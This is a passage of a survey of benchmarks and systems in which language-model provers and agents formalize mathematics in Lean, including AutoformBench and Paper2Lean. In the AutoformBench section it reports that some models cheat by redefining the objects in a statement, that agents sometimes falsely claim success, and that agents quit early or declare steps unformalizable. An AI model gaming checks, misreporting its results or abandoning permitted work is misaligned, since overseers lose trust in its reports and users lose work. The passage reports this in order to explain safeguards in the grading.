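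One FATE-H problem concerns the field F₄ with four elements and a variable t. The task is to prove that the field of rational functions F₄(t) is a Galois extension of its subfield F₄(t⁴ + t). This is an application of a general theorem, by which an extension is Galois if some polynomial over the smaller field has distinct roots that all lie in the larger field and generate it. The polynomial X⁴ + X − (t⁴ + t) works. Every a in F₄ satisfies a⁴ = a and a + a = 0, and fourth powers distribute over sums in this field, so

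(t + a)⁴ + (t + a) = t⁴ + t + a⁴ + a = t⁴ + t.

The four elements t + a are therefore distinct roots, and together they generate F₄(t). In Lean, the subfield has its own type, so a proof must also move the polynomial's coefficients between that type and the type of rational functions.

Eight models had 64 attempts per problem, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The best two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, each proved 3 of the 100 FATE-H problems, and no model proved any FATE-X problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 62.7% of the problems in FATE-M, a companion set of 150 textbook exercises.

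The models usually wrote an ordinary mathematical proof before the Lean code, and experts graded these written proofs for four of the models. The table compares the share of written proofs that were correct, from one attempt, with the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts produced a correct Lean proof.

| Model | FATE-H, written | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, written | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
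| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

PhD students and postdocs in algebra, working without Lean and with two and a half hours for five problems, scored 73% on FATE-H and 21% on FATE-X. R1 was therefore about as good as they were at the mathematics, but it never produced a valid Lean proof.

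Jiang and colleagues examined the Lean code that followed R1's 71 correct written proofs. In 70 cases R1 cited Mathlib theorems or definitions that do not exist or misused real ones, and in 70 it made mistakes with Lean's syntax or types. The Lean proof never departed from the written argument. R1 also altered the opening lines of the file in 63 cases, so some of its failures had little to do with algebra or Mathlib. On the FATE-X problems with new definitions, models rarely wrote auxiliary lemmas about those definitions, although no one had already proved any.

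These scores are out of date. Seed-Prover 1.5, released in December 2025, uses compiler feedback, searches the library and splits proofs into lemmas. Requena and colleagues call its performance excellent on both PutnamBench and the FATE benchmarks.

### Single steps of a proof: FormalML

RLMEval and FATE test whole theorems, but much of condition checking consists of smaller obligations, such as showing that a function is continuous or that a constant is positive. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,937 such obligations from existing proofs. Of these, 2,907 are about optimization and come from Optlib, the library behind SITA's templates. The other 2,030 are about probability and come from a library about the error of machine-learning models.

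Yang and colleagues wrote a Lean command that records the state of a proof before and after a given line, or before and after a block of three or five lines. It turns the difference into a separate theorem. About four fifths of the problems correspond to a single line. One of them, shortened here and with its proof filled in, is evidently a step in showing that the Lasso penalty μ‖x‖₁ is continuous:

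```lean
example (x y : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n)) (μ ε : ℝ)
    (old : |μ * (∑ i, |y i|) - μ * (∑ i, |x i|)| ≤ ε) :
    |μ * ∑ i, (|y i| - |x i|)| ≤ ε := by
  rw [Finset.sum_sub_distrib, mul_sub]
  exact old
```

The mathematics is trivial, since the proof only has to split one sum into two and multiply out.

Optlib's 2024 theorem on the proximal gradient method required this continuity, so the problem is a small piece of the kind of work the Lasso example required. A probability problem in the set is to prove that exp(tX) is measurable when X is, which follows from one lemma in the library.

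| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| STP, a 7-billion-parameter prover | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without reasoning | 62.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 49.3% |
| Six of Lean's automatic proof commands, combined | 48.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with reasoning | 39.5% |

The provers in the table had 32 attempts per problem, and none solved more than 27% on the first attempt. Lean's own commands, which involve no language model, did better than five of the ten prover configurations that Yang and colleagues tested. On five-line obligations, STP's success rate dropped to 33%, even with 128 attempts.

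DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did much worse when it wrote out its reasoning. In one problem, it only had to replace a + b by 1 in an expression, given that a + b = 1. It wrote 237 lines and planned the argument several times. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to overthinking by models trained mainly on competition problems. Such a model also often splits a simple goal into several smaller ones, and may state one of them incorrectly.

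For 1,547 of the problems, the original proof explicitly cites other theorems. Yang and colleagues tested provers on these problems with the cited theorems in the prompt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning improved from 58.4% to 71.9%, but most provers gained less than 5 points. STP lost about 2 points when the prompt mixed the cited theorems with irrelevant ones in a list of 20. STP had solved the continuity problem above without help. Given a list of candidate lemmas, several of them about ordinal numbers, it tried to derive the bound from the distance between x and y, using the false claim that the difference between |yᵢ| and |xᵢ| always has the same size as yᵢ − xᵢ.

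FormalML is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of condition checking alone, because its definitions are fixed and its steps are short. But its problems are not always the steps that the original proofs needed. When a line changes the goal without finishing it, the original proof must derive the old goal from the new one, but in the extracted problem the prover assumes the old goal and must prove the new one. The reversal makes no difference in the continuity example, where each inequality implies the other. In another example, the original line shows that the left side of |…| ≤ a‖x − y‖ is zero, which reduces the goal to 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖. In the extracted problem, the prover has to prove only 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖, which follows at once from a > 0, and can skip showing that the left side is zero. Yang and colleagues do not report how common such cases are.

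All the provers were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Two of them scored substantially higher, especially on the first attempt, after Yang and colleagues trained them further on correct proofs of about 88,000 obligations from other Lean projects.

### Library search, supporting lemmas and agents

Category theory describes mathematical structures through the maps between them, and its proofs depend heavily on general definitions from the library. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 formalized problems in category theory. Claude Opus 4.5, the best general-purpose model, solved 12 with four attempts per problem, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved 9 with 32 attempts per problem.

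Xu and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to separate the effects of compiler feedback and library search. The model solved 8 problems in four independent attempts, 12 when it made up to four attempts in sequence and saw Lean's errors after each failure, and 20 when it could also search the library. The best system with both aids, based on GPT-5.2, solved 24. Search helped more here than in Requena and colleagues' PutnamBench tests, presumably because a category theory proof depends more on finding the right library definition. GPT-5.2's score fell to 14 when it was given the problems only in words and had to write the formal statements itself.

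Claude solved 55% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, which Xu and colleagues describe as a collapse. But half of each difficulty rating was based on how many models, working with feedback and search, had solved the problem, so problems the models could not solve were likely to be rated hard.

TheoremBench directly measures how much supporting results help a prover. Pham and colleagues collected nearly 100 classical theorems, such as those on a well-known list by the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, and stated them in two versions. The plain version has only the theorem, while the other adds the earlier results used in the original proof as explicit hypotheses, so that a prover can cite them without proving them. With 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 5.3% of the theorems in the plain version and 26.3% in the other, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B went from 5.3% to 12.3%. An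 older Goedel prover that does not reason before answering stayed at 3.5%. The percentages fit a set of 57 theorems, of which DeepSeek's prover would have solved 3 in the plain version and 15 in the other.

CAM-Bench takes its problems from textbooks on optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis, and restores the definitions and assumptions that each exercise takes from the surrounding chapter. GPT-5.4 solved 11.7% of the problems with 32 independent attempts and 44% as an agent that could compile its code and use Lean tools. The agent used about 2 million tokens per problem, compared with 0.26 to 0.7 million for the setups without an agent. On a random sample of 200 problems, with eight hours for each, M2F, the successor to SITA, solved 143 and another agent, Aristotle, solved 125.

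The causes of failure also shifted. In CAM-Bench's analysis, 73% of the failed single-pass proofs had trouble with the library, such as invented lemmas or missing theory, and 72% were not divided into suitable steps; some had both problems. Among M2F's 57 failures, 54% had library trouble, while 68% still involved poor division into steps or loss of control over a long proof.

### Translating statements

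In nearly all of these tests, people had already checked the formal statement. Translating the statement from words is a separate task, and *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that specialize in it. Each model produced eight candidate translations per statement. The table gives the share of statements for which at least one candidate compiled, and the share for which a language model judged at least one compiling candidate to match the original. FormalMATH-Lite contains contest-style and undergraduate problems.

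| Translator | FormalMATH-Lite, compiles | FormalMATH-Lite, matches | FATE-X, compiles | FATE-X, matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 99.3% | 76.2% | 28% | 5% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 99.1% | 94.6% | 29% | 13% |
| ReForm-8B | 99.1% | 94.1% | 45% | 21% |
| ReForm-32B | 99.1% | 95.5% | 39% | 25% |
| MathForm-8B | 100% | 95.1% | 54% | 37% |

ReForm-8B scored 94% on contest-style statements but 21% on FATE-X. The best translator, Pu and colleagues' own MathForm-8B, failed to produce a matching candidate for nearly two thirds of the FATE-X problems. Compiling was also a major obstacle on FATE-X, whereas almost everything compiled on FormalMATH-Lite.

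The figures for matching are probably too high. Pu and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 200 examples, and it was right 89% of the time. Their other statistics imply that it accepted about 13 of every 100 statements that the experts had rejected. Since the judge has to accept only one of eight candidates for a match, such mistakes mostly raise the scores. A user who receives eight candidates still has to find the correct one.

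Pu and colleagues tested their data-generating process and found that library search can help more when combined with feedback. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b produced matching translations for 9% of FATE-X in a single attempt. Library search alone left this at 9%, up to three rounds of feedback alone raised it to 17%, and the two together raised it to 26%.

### Why a low score has no single explanation

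A prover may fail on a research benchmark because the mathematics is too hard, because the library lacks something the prover needs, because it cannot use a long file, or because it searches badly for lemmas or a proof. A pass rate does not separate these causes.

Some benchmarks partly separate mathematical difficulty from the difficulty of writing Lean. Expert grading in FATE shows that DeepSeek-R1 had the right mathematics for most of FATE-H, so mathematical difficulty cannot explain its score of zero there. In FATE-X, two thirds of its informal proofs were wrong, so many of its attempts would have failed even with perfect Lean. RLMEval did not grade the mathematics separately. Carleson's theorem has the longest human proofs and the lowest easy-mode rate in RLMEval, but the low rate could reflect hard arguments, a long and unfamiliar file, or the 1,024-token limit.

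Missing lemmas are easier to study, because an experimenter can supply them. RLMEval's easy mode and TheoremBench both show large gains for the best prover with supplied lemmas. However, a lemma's presence also suggests that it is useful in the proof, so the gain combines the work saved with the effect of this hint. The experiment also does not apply directly to FATE-X, where nobody had written the lemmas about the new definitions.

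The effect of long context is the least clear. Poiroux and colleagues suspect that provers trained on self-contained theorems cope badly with a long file, but they did not test the same theorems in shorter files. STP's losses in FormalML show that irrelevant lemmas can hurt a prover's performance, though those lemmas are a much smaller distraction than a research project's thousands of lines. LeanCat's comparison isolates the effect of library search for one model, but the MathForm result suggests that the benefit of search depends on the system's other abilities. Fixing one weakness may therefore not improve results until another is fixed too.

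The scores also depend on which system was tested and when. RLMEval's 10%, FATE-H's 3% and FormalML's 63% all come from models that wrote proofs without seeing Lean's response. Agents raised scores within months. On CAM-Bench, the same model went from 12% to 44% when run as an agent. By late 2026, the harder question was whether an agent could also write the definitions and supporting theory that people had provided in most of these benchmarks. AutoformBench tests this.

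## Agents that must build the missing theory: AutoformBench

In November 2026, Arnal and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, released AutoformBench, a set of 341 theorems whose proofs mostly need definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. An agent receives one formal statement at a time, along with the textbook's proof and a budget of $200. It has to build the missing theory and finish the proof in Lean.

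### Choosing and checking the tasks

The theorems come from 24 openly available texts. Most are lecture notes from MIT's free online courses, and the others include the Stacks Project and several monographs on statistics and optimization. Arnal and colleagues picked theorems with hard proofs that Mathlib does not directly cover, but that are close enough to its existing material for an agent to make real progress within the budget.

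Specialists with at least PhD-level training, hired through the annotation company Labelbox, formalized each theorem and every definition needed to state it. An independent expert reviewed each result, and so did the AutoformBench team, with help from language models. The team then replaced 1,155 proofs with `sorry`. Of the 341 tasks, 230 have one such gap. The other 111 have a median of five, and one has 59. An agent solves a task only if it fills every gap.

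In one case the formal statement corrects a mistake that made the book's proposition unprovable. The proposition concerns a submodular function F, which assigns a number to every subset of a finite set V, with diminishing returns as the subsets grow. It also assumes F(∅) = 0. The book gives the smallest value of F as F(V) minus the smallest ‖s‖₁ among certain vectors s, but this difference should be halved. If V has one element and F(V) = −3, the only such vector is s = −3, so the printed formula gives −3 − 3 = −6, while the smallest value of F is −3.

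### One run, from statement to verdict

Each task is a folder of files, in a format taken from Lean Eval, a benchmark that Lean's developers maintain. One file contains the trusted statement and its definitions. The agent edits a copy of this file and can put helper lemmas in a second one. It has no internet access.

The agent first reads the instructions, the statement and nearly always the textbook excerpt. It then searches Mathlib for useful results with Loogle, which finds declarations by name or by the shape of a statement. Where the library has nothing suitable, the agent writes its own definitions and lemmas. It can test fragments in a scratch session (REPL), which returns Lean's response at once. Then it compiles the whole project, reads the errors, edits the files and compiles again. On a panel of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made a median of 62 searches, 36 scratch runs and 20 builds per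 run. Gemini 3.7 Flash searched less and ran Lean far more, with medians of about 47, 107 and 69.

Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. The model then writes a summary of the conversation and continues from it, while the files stay unchanged. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 101 of its 180 solved tasks only after at least one such summary. None of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs required one.

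The agent ends the run by reporting the task as solved or unsolved. If it reports failure before using a tenth of the budget, the benchmark's software usually rejects the report and tells the agent to continue, because building the missing lemmas is part of the task.

The agent's report does not affect the score. A program copies only the submitted proof files into a fresh copy of the folder and checks them there. Arnal and colleagues call this clean-room grading, and consider it necessary because many frontier models tend to cheat, for example by using Lean's syntax to redefine the objects in the statement. Lean's *Comparator* does the checking. According to its documentation, it accepts a theorem only if the theorem has the same statement as the trusted copy, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel. A separately written kernel, Nanoda, then checks the proof again. Of the agents'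 2,969 reports, only 10 disagreed with the grader, and in all 10 the agent falsely claimed success.

### Results for nine models

| Model | Tasks solved, of 341 | Solved if every run had ended at its first report of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 138 |
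| Kimi K3 | 165 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 |

Of the tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models and 59 by none. Astra was the only model to solve another 66. The other eight models together solved 216, only five more than Opus 5 solved by itself, so the weaker models added very little. The same tasks seem to be hard for different models.

The models' average success rate was 66.4% on tasks with one gap and 32.5% on tasks with several. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since a run that fills seven of eight gaps counts as a failure. Astra solved 208 of the 230 one-gap tasks and 73 of the 111 tasks with several gaps.

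Repeating a run rarely changed the outcome. Sol and Gemini each ran the 72-task panel three times, and each got the same result every time on 69 tasks. The single-pass provers in the earlier benchmarks depended on dozens of independent attempts, whereas an agent already makes many attempts within one run.

The budget was seldom the limit either. Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs used it up, and in the rest, the model stopped before reaching it. Astra is a partial exception because 21 of its 60 failures hit the $200 cap, so a larger budget might raise its score. The whole evaluation cost about $125,600, and 62% of that went to failed runs.

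### Where the work lay

In Astra's 281 solutions, definitions and lemmas that Astra added make up 94% of the code that the final proofs depend on. The proofs of the graded theorems make up the other 6%. Astra added definitions in 73% of the solutions and lemmas in 93%. The median solution has 300 lines, with 20 lemmas and 3 definitions, while the median statement needs only 22 lines of local definitions. The longest solution has 2,640 lines. Even in one-gap tasks, which look like ordinary theorem proving, the added definitions and lemmas make up 93% of the code.

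The 94% probably overstates how much theory Mathlib was missing. Anyone who writes a long proof breaks it into lemmas, and these count as supporting code even when each is only a step in one argument. The new definitions are better evidence of missing theory, because an agent usually needs one when Mathlib has no suitable definition for something the proof uses.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on the ability to build missing theory. They point out that Astra's solutions tend to be longer on tasks that fewer models solved, with a correlation of −0.84. They also found little sign that any model specializes in a field. But difficulty varied greatly between books. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, while none solved more than 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves. Six models solved all eight tasks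 from a monograph on sparsity penalties, such as the Lasso penalty. Of the 59 tasks that no model solved, 15 are about elliptic curves and 10 about Lie groups and Lie algebras.

Missing theory could explain these differences if Mathlib is further from the elliptic curve results than from the statistical ones. However, proofs also get longer when the mathematics is harder, so the correlation could reflect either missing theory or difficulty. AutoformBench does not include a direct test, which would give agents the missing lemmas and measure how many more tasks they solve, much as RLMEval's easy mode did for small provers.

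Two cases outside the benchmark suggest that formalizing missing theory can be most of the work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the Lean version of an OpenAI model's 18-page resolution of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. The Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof uses a deep result that nobody had formalized. On a much smaller scale, slides from Meta (2026) report that an open Lean Eval problem was solved by reusing library code from ATLAS, the company's project to formalize textbooks.

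### An unfinished proof of Bézout's theorem

Arnal and colleagues describe where some failed runs stopped, though they do not discuss each of the 59 unsolved tasks. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 tried to prove Bézout's theorem. Suppose that polynomials f and g of degrees m and n, with no common factor, define two curves in the projective plane over an algebraically closed field. The theorem says that the curves meet in exactly mn points, counted with multiplicity, so a point of tangency, for example, counts more than once.

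The standard proof counts dimensions. The homogeneous polynomials of degree d in three variables form a space of dimension h(d) = (d + 1)(d + 2)/2. Those in the ideal generated by f and g have the form af + bg, where a has degree d − m and b has degree d − n. Two pairs (a, b) give the same polynomial only if they differ by (cg, −cf) for some c of degree d − m − n. For large d, the dimension that remains after dividing out the ideal is therefore

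h(d) − h(d − m) − h(d − n) + h(d − m − n) = mn.

One must still show that this number is the sum of the multiplicities at the intersection points, where each multiplicity is the dimension of an algebra attached to the point.

On paper, the argument takes a page or two for a reader who knows the algebra. A Lean proof needs the claim about pairs (a, b) stated as a theorem about an exact sequence (the Koszul complex), and then needs a theory of the local algebras. Opus 5 made 55 searches and wrote 442 lines, but left the part about exact sequences unfinished.

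The same model, Opus 5, succeeded when Arnal and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same budget and Lean tools. It made 38 searches and wrote 1,740 lines, including both the dimension count and the local theory. Over the whole benchmark, Claude Code solved 218 tasks and the standard setup solved 211. Claude Code solved 20 tasks that the standard setup missed. In 18 of these, both runs followed the same mathematical plan, but the standard run stopped with one or two gaps still open. Failures of this kind do not come from a missing idea or a definition beyond the model's ability.

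The rule against stopping early recovered 39 proofs for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 41 for Gemini, as the last column of the table reflects. Opus 4.8 had to continue under the rule in 134 runs and solved none of those tasks.

*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole papers, reports a similar problem. An earlier version of the system let agents declare a step impossible to formalize if its estimated proof exceeded a fixed number of lines, and they did so almost as often as they submitted work. The revised rules accept only concrete defects, such as a false statement, and require the agent to write any missing helper lemma. The revised version produced a complete formal proof for a paper that the earlier one had not finished in twelve days. The agent that revises the plan could also now read the source proof, which may have helped.

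### What happens without Lean's feedback

Arnal and colleagues tested how much the tools matter by running Sol and Gemini without them on the 230 one-gap tasks. Each model received the statement, its definitions and the textbook proof in a single request and had to answer with a finished file. Sol solved 6 tasks (2.6%), compared with 163 (70.9%) as an agent. Gemini solved 3, compared with 148. Sol's six included the optimality conditions for the Lasso. All nine models had solved all nine of these tasks as agents, so a single attempt succeeded only on easy tasks.

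A single request takes away the tools and the chance to revise at the same time. A second experiment kept the agent and removed individual tools on the 72-task panel:

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No scratch session | 45 | 36 |
| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| No build command | 39 | 24 |
| Neither scratch session nor build | 4 | 1 |
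| Files only | 1 | 1 |

The build command and the scratch session can largely replace each other, at least for Sol, which used the scratch session to recreate the build command on 26 tasks. Without either, the agents solved almost nothing, though they could still spend up to $200 reading, searching and editing. This is less surprising given how long the solutions are, since one error anywhere makes the whole file fail, as with SITA.

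Feedback makes less difference where proofs are shorter. *OProver* (2026) reports that removing feedback lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter prover with 32 attempts from 91.8% to 87.7% on miniF2F, and from 9.0% to 5.7% on PutnamBench. Feedback also helps only if the prover can use it. In *LEAP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the problems with 128 independent attempts, and 36.6% with one attempt that it could revise up to 20 times. The specialized Goedel-Prover-V2-32B gained nothing from revising. Training on finished proofs does not seem to teach a prover to read errors or keep track of a long revision.

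Removing Loogle hardly mattered, but Sol could still look through files, and its median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55. In the category theory experiments of Xu and colleagues, an agent that could not search the library at all solved none of the hardest problems. The two results are consistent, because AutoformBench shows only that one search tool is dispensable.

### What happens without the textbook

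Removing the textbook also changed little. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. These totals are below the main results because these runs used lower reasoning settings. Neither difference is statistically significant, even though both models read the textbook in over 93% of the runs where it was available.

The book helped on some individual tasks, including the Nagell–Lutz theorem. By this theorem, a rational point of finite order on a curve y² = x³ + Ax + B with integer coefficients has integer coordinates, and either y = 0 or y² divides 4A³ + 27B². For example, the point (2, 3) on y² = x³ + 1 has order 6, and y² = 9 divides 4A³ + 27B² = 27. Opus 5 finished this task when it had the book. Without the book, it built much of the necessary machinery but never connected it to the argument about points of finite order.

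On another task, Opus 5 did better without the book. The theorem applies soft-thresholding, the operation from the Lasso example, to the singular values of a matrix. When Opus 5 followed the book's argument, it lost a condition on the rank and got stuck. Without the book, it found a different proof.

Arnal and colleagues attribute the small overall effect to the models' strong knowledge of mathematics. This is plausible for well-known theorems in public lecture notes, which the models may well have seen in training, but it may not apply to a new paper, whose proof no model has seen.

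### Why this is not a test of translation

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) hold that translating a whole text faithfully is much harder than proving a theorem that someone has already translated correctly. In AutoformBench, experts do the translation. The agent cannot replace the theorem with an easier one, because Comparator would reject the submission.

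Because the statement is fixed, mistakes in the agent's own definitions also cannot change which theorem is proved. Suppose an agent defines the multiplicity of an intersection point incorrectly in its helper file. The experts' statement of Bézout's theorem still uses their definition. Either the agent fails to connect the two definitions and the proof does not compile, or it finds a valid proof of the experts' theorem despite the mistake. When an agent works from a paper, its own definitions appear in the theorem statement, so a mistake in them can change the theorem's meaning.

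The benchmark could not automatically grade definitions written by the solver. Lean's documentation for Comparator gives the example of a task that asks whether a conjecture is true. The solver must define a proposition, meant to be "true" or "false", and prove it equivalent to the conjecture. But a solver could define the proposition as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. This answer would pass every check without settling whether the conjecture is true, so a person has to review it. AutoformBench avoids the problem by leaving only proofs open.

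A successful run also does not show that the book's proof is correct, since the agent may use a different one. The new code may not be good enough for Mathlib either, and mathematicians have disagreed about whether the code in the larger formalizations meets that standard.

AutoformBench leaves out areas of mathematics where Mathlib offers too little to start from. While assembling MathAdv, Yuan and colleagues found such a gap in Riemannian geometry. Nobody could yet state or prove some problems in Lean because Mathlib lacked specialized definitions and results such as the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which bounds the volumes of balls in a curved space. Each AutoformBench task also has its own folder, so an agent cannot reuse the theory it builds for one theorem in the next, although formalizing a paper would require such reuse.

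## Systems that formalize whole papers

In AutoformBench, experts write the formal statements and an agent only has to prove them. A system that starts from a paper must also write the statements and every definition they use, and keep them all consistent. Bai and colleagues released Paper2Lean in 2026 to do this for papers on mathematical optimization, the field in which Li and colleagues had tested SITA.

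### From a PDF to a Lean project

Paper2Lean converts the PDF to text. An agent then reads the whole paper and lists its mathematical items: assumptions, definitions, algorithms, lemmas, theorems, and remarks with mathematical content. It also adds items for results cited from elsewhere and for definitions of constructions that the paper uses but doesn't define. Authors often state an assumption once, at the start of a section, and then rely on it without repeating it, so the agent copies such assumptions to every result they affect.

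Each item names the items it depends on, and these links form a dependency graph. Paper2Lean rejects a graph with a cycle and sorts the items into layers, so that everything an item depends on lies in an earlier layer. One of the test papers, by Beck and Teboulle, introduced FISTA, an accelerated version of the proximal gradient method from the Lasso example. Its graph begins with definitions of the general problem and the proximal step. The main theorem depends directly on these two definitions and on four lemmas. For a constant step size, it gives the bound

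F(xₖ) − F(x⋆) ≤ 2L‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(k + 1)².

In Paper2Lean, several agents work on each statement. A formalizer looks for suitable definitions in Mathlib and in a shared library, then writes the Lean statement with `sorry` as its proof. A checker compares its meaning with the paper's text, and a repairer fixes any mismatch. The checker and repairer repeat this until the checker accepts the statement, and Paper2Lean then freezes it.

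Paper2Lean then proves the items layer by layer. Agents can prove all the items in one layer at the same time, but they start the next layer only after every item in the current one compiles. For each item, a planner divides the proof into smaller goals and a prover works on them using Lean's feedback. If the prover gets stuck, it reports what went wrong and the planner revises the plan. A finished proof must have no errors, no `sorry` and no added axioms. The statements stay frozen, except that Paper2Lean may add a missing assumption to a statement if repeated rounds fail and the planner identifies that assumption.

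After a batch of papers has been formalized, another agent looks for definitions that several projects share. For example, two of the test papers use the ε-enlargement of an operator, a version of the operator that tolerates an error of size ε. Bai and colleagues propose replacing the two separate Lean definitions with one in the shared library and rebuilding both projects. Each paper's algorithms and main theorems stay in its own project.

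### An audit of twenty papers

Bai and colleagues ran Paper2Lean with GPT-5.6 Terra on 20 optimization papers totaling 411 pages. All 20 projects compiled without `sorry`. Four experts in optimization and Lean compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts reading each paper. They called a statement faithful if it kept the meaning and scope of the original in the context of the whole paper.

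They judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. (The counts for the individual papers add up to 497 items, which would make it 95.2%.) Thirteen papers had no unfaithful items, about a third had at least one, and four contained most of the errors. Lean had accepted all of these projects in full, including the ones with unfaithful items.

The experts corrected the errors and rewrote some definitions that were faithful but awkward. One definition of a moving point took its velocity, its acceleration and the gradient of the function as separate inputs, so every later theorem needed extra hypotheses to connect them. The experts used Mathlib's own derivatives instead. Mathlib defines the derivative as zero where none exists, so the later theorems still have to assume that the path is differentiable. The released corpus has 494 Lean files with 110,910 lines, about 270 for each page of the papers.

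Changing the model made little difference to the results. On three papers with 81 items, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each wrote 80 statements that matched the extracted text, and each proved all 81 items when given the same set of statements. DeepSeek used 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT for the proofs.

### What changed besides the models

Paper2Lean improved on SITA, whose files often had missing proofs. Part of the improvement came from newer models, but Paper2Lean also had a prepared library, more capable agents and a large budget.

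The shared library, Foundation, has 48,005 lines on topics such as weak convergence, monotone operators and differential equations. M2F, the agent from SITA's developers, produced much of it by formalizing part of a textbook, and Bai and colleagues added theorems from Optlib. A SITA template covered one family of algorithms, whereas Foundation supplies general theory from which an agent can choose. For instance, it has results about any nonexpansive map, meaning one that never increases the distance between two points. To use such a result, an agent must prove that the map in the paper it is formalizing is nonexpansive, so the agent checks the result's conditions by proving them.

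Paper2Lean's agents have more freedom than SITA's model had. They can inspect the state of a proof, search the library, add lemmas and change their plan. Not counting a final stage that shortens the proofs, they used about 2.2 billion tokens on the 20 papers, an average of 111 million per paper. The most they used on one paper was 275 million.

Bai and colleagues did not run Paper2Lean without Foundation or compare it with other systems, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. All 20 items in the FISTA project were faithful even though it imports nothing from Foundation. But that paper works in ordinary n-dimensional space, while 14 of the others needed Foundation's theory of weak convergence. The 20 papers come from a narrow area, mostly accelerated algorithms and related differential equations, and Paper2Lean might do much worse in a field with less support in the library.

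### A remark that assumes its own conclusion

One unfaithful statement comes from a paper by Abbas and Attouch about a path x(t) in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Points xₖ converge weakly to x if ⟨xₖ, v⟩ tends to ⟨x, v⟩ for every fixed vector v. They converge strongly if ‖xₖ − x‖ tends to zero, which is a stronger condition. For example, an infinite sequence of perpendicular unit vectors converges weakly to zero but not strongly.

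A function Φ has the Kadec–Klee property if weak convergence of xₖ to x, together with convergence of Φ(xₖ) to Φ(x), implies strong convergence. The function Φ(x) = ½‖x‖² has it, because

‖xₖ − x‖² = ‖xₖ‖² − 2⟨xₖ, x⟩ + ‖x‖²

and the right-hand side tends to ‖x‖² − 2‖x‖² + ‖x‖² = 0.

Abbas and Attouch remark that if Φ has this property, the path x(t) converges strongly. Here is Paper2Lean's version, shortened, with `WeakLim u a` for "u converges weakly to a":

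```lean
theorem kadec_klee_property (Φ : H → EReal) :
    (∀ (u : ℕ → H) (a : H), WeakLim u a →
      Tendsto (fun k ↦ Φ (u k)) atTop (𝓝 (Φ a)) → Tendsto u atTop (𝓝 a)) →
    (∀ (u : ℕ → H) (a : H), WeakLim u a →
      Tendsto (fun k ↦ Φ (u k)) atTop (𝓝 (Φ a)) → Tendsto u atTop (𝓝 a)) := id
```

The assumption and the conclusion are the same, so the theorem shows only that a function with the Kadec–Klee property has that property. Its proof is `id`, the function that returns its input. The path x(t) does not appear.

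A faithful version would have taken little extra work. Earlier results in the paper show that x(t) converges weakly to some point x∞ and that Φ(x(t)) tends to Φ(x∞). Applying the property to any sequence of times that tends to infinity gives strong convergence. The paper replaces these steps with the phrase "by a similar argument". The formalizer translated only the definition that followed, and the checker accepted the result.

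### A theorem that assumes the steps of its proof

The other example, from a paper by Adly and Attouch, is harder to spot. A point z(t) moves downhill on a convex function f against dry friction of strength r. Where the gradient has length at most r, friction holds the point still. Elsewhere its velocity is −S(∇f(z)), where S shortens a vector by r. S is the soft-thresholding from the Lasso example, applied to the length of a whole vector. The theorem says that the speed never increases and that t times the speed tends to zero.

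This is a shortened form of the generated statement, where `g` is the gradient of f, `v` is the velocity, and `A t (v t)` is the rate at which the gradient changes along the path:

```lean
theorem theorem_3_1
    -- assumptions of the theorem in the paper
    (convex : ConvexOn ℝ univ f) (below : ∃ m, ∀ x, m ≤ f x)
    (sol : IsDryGrad r g z v t₀) (g_lip : LocallyLipschitz g)
    (start : r < ‖g (z t₀)‖)
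    -- steps of the proof in the paper
    (V : H → H) (V_lip : LocallyLipschitz V)
    (V_zero : ∀ x, V x = 0 ↔ ‖g x‖ ≤ r)
    (v_eq : ∀ t ≥ t₀, v t = V (z t))
    (v_lim : Tendsto v atTop (𝓝 0))
    (still : ∀ s ≥ t₀, V (z s) = 0 → ∀ t ≥ s, z t = z s)
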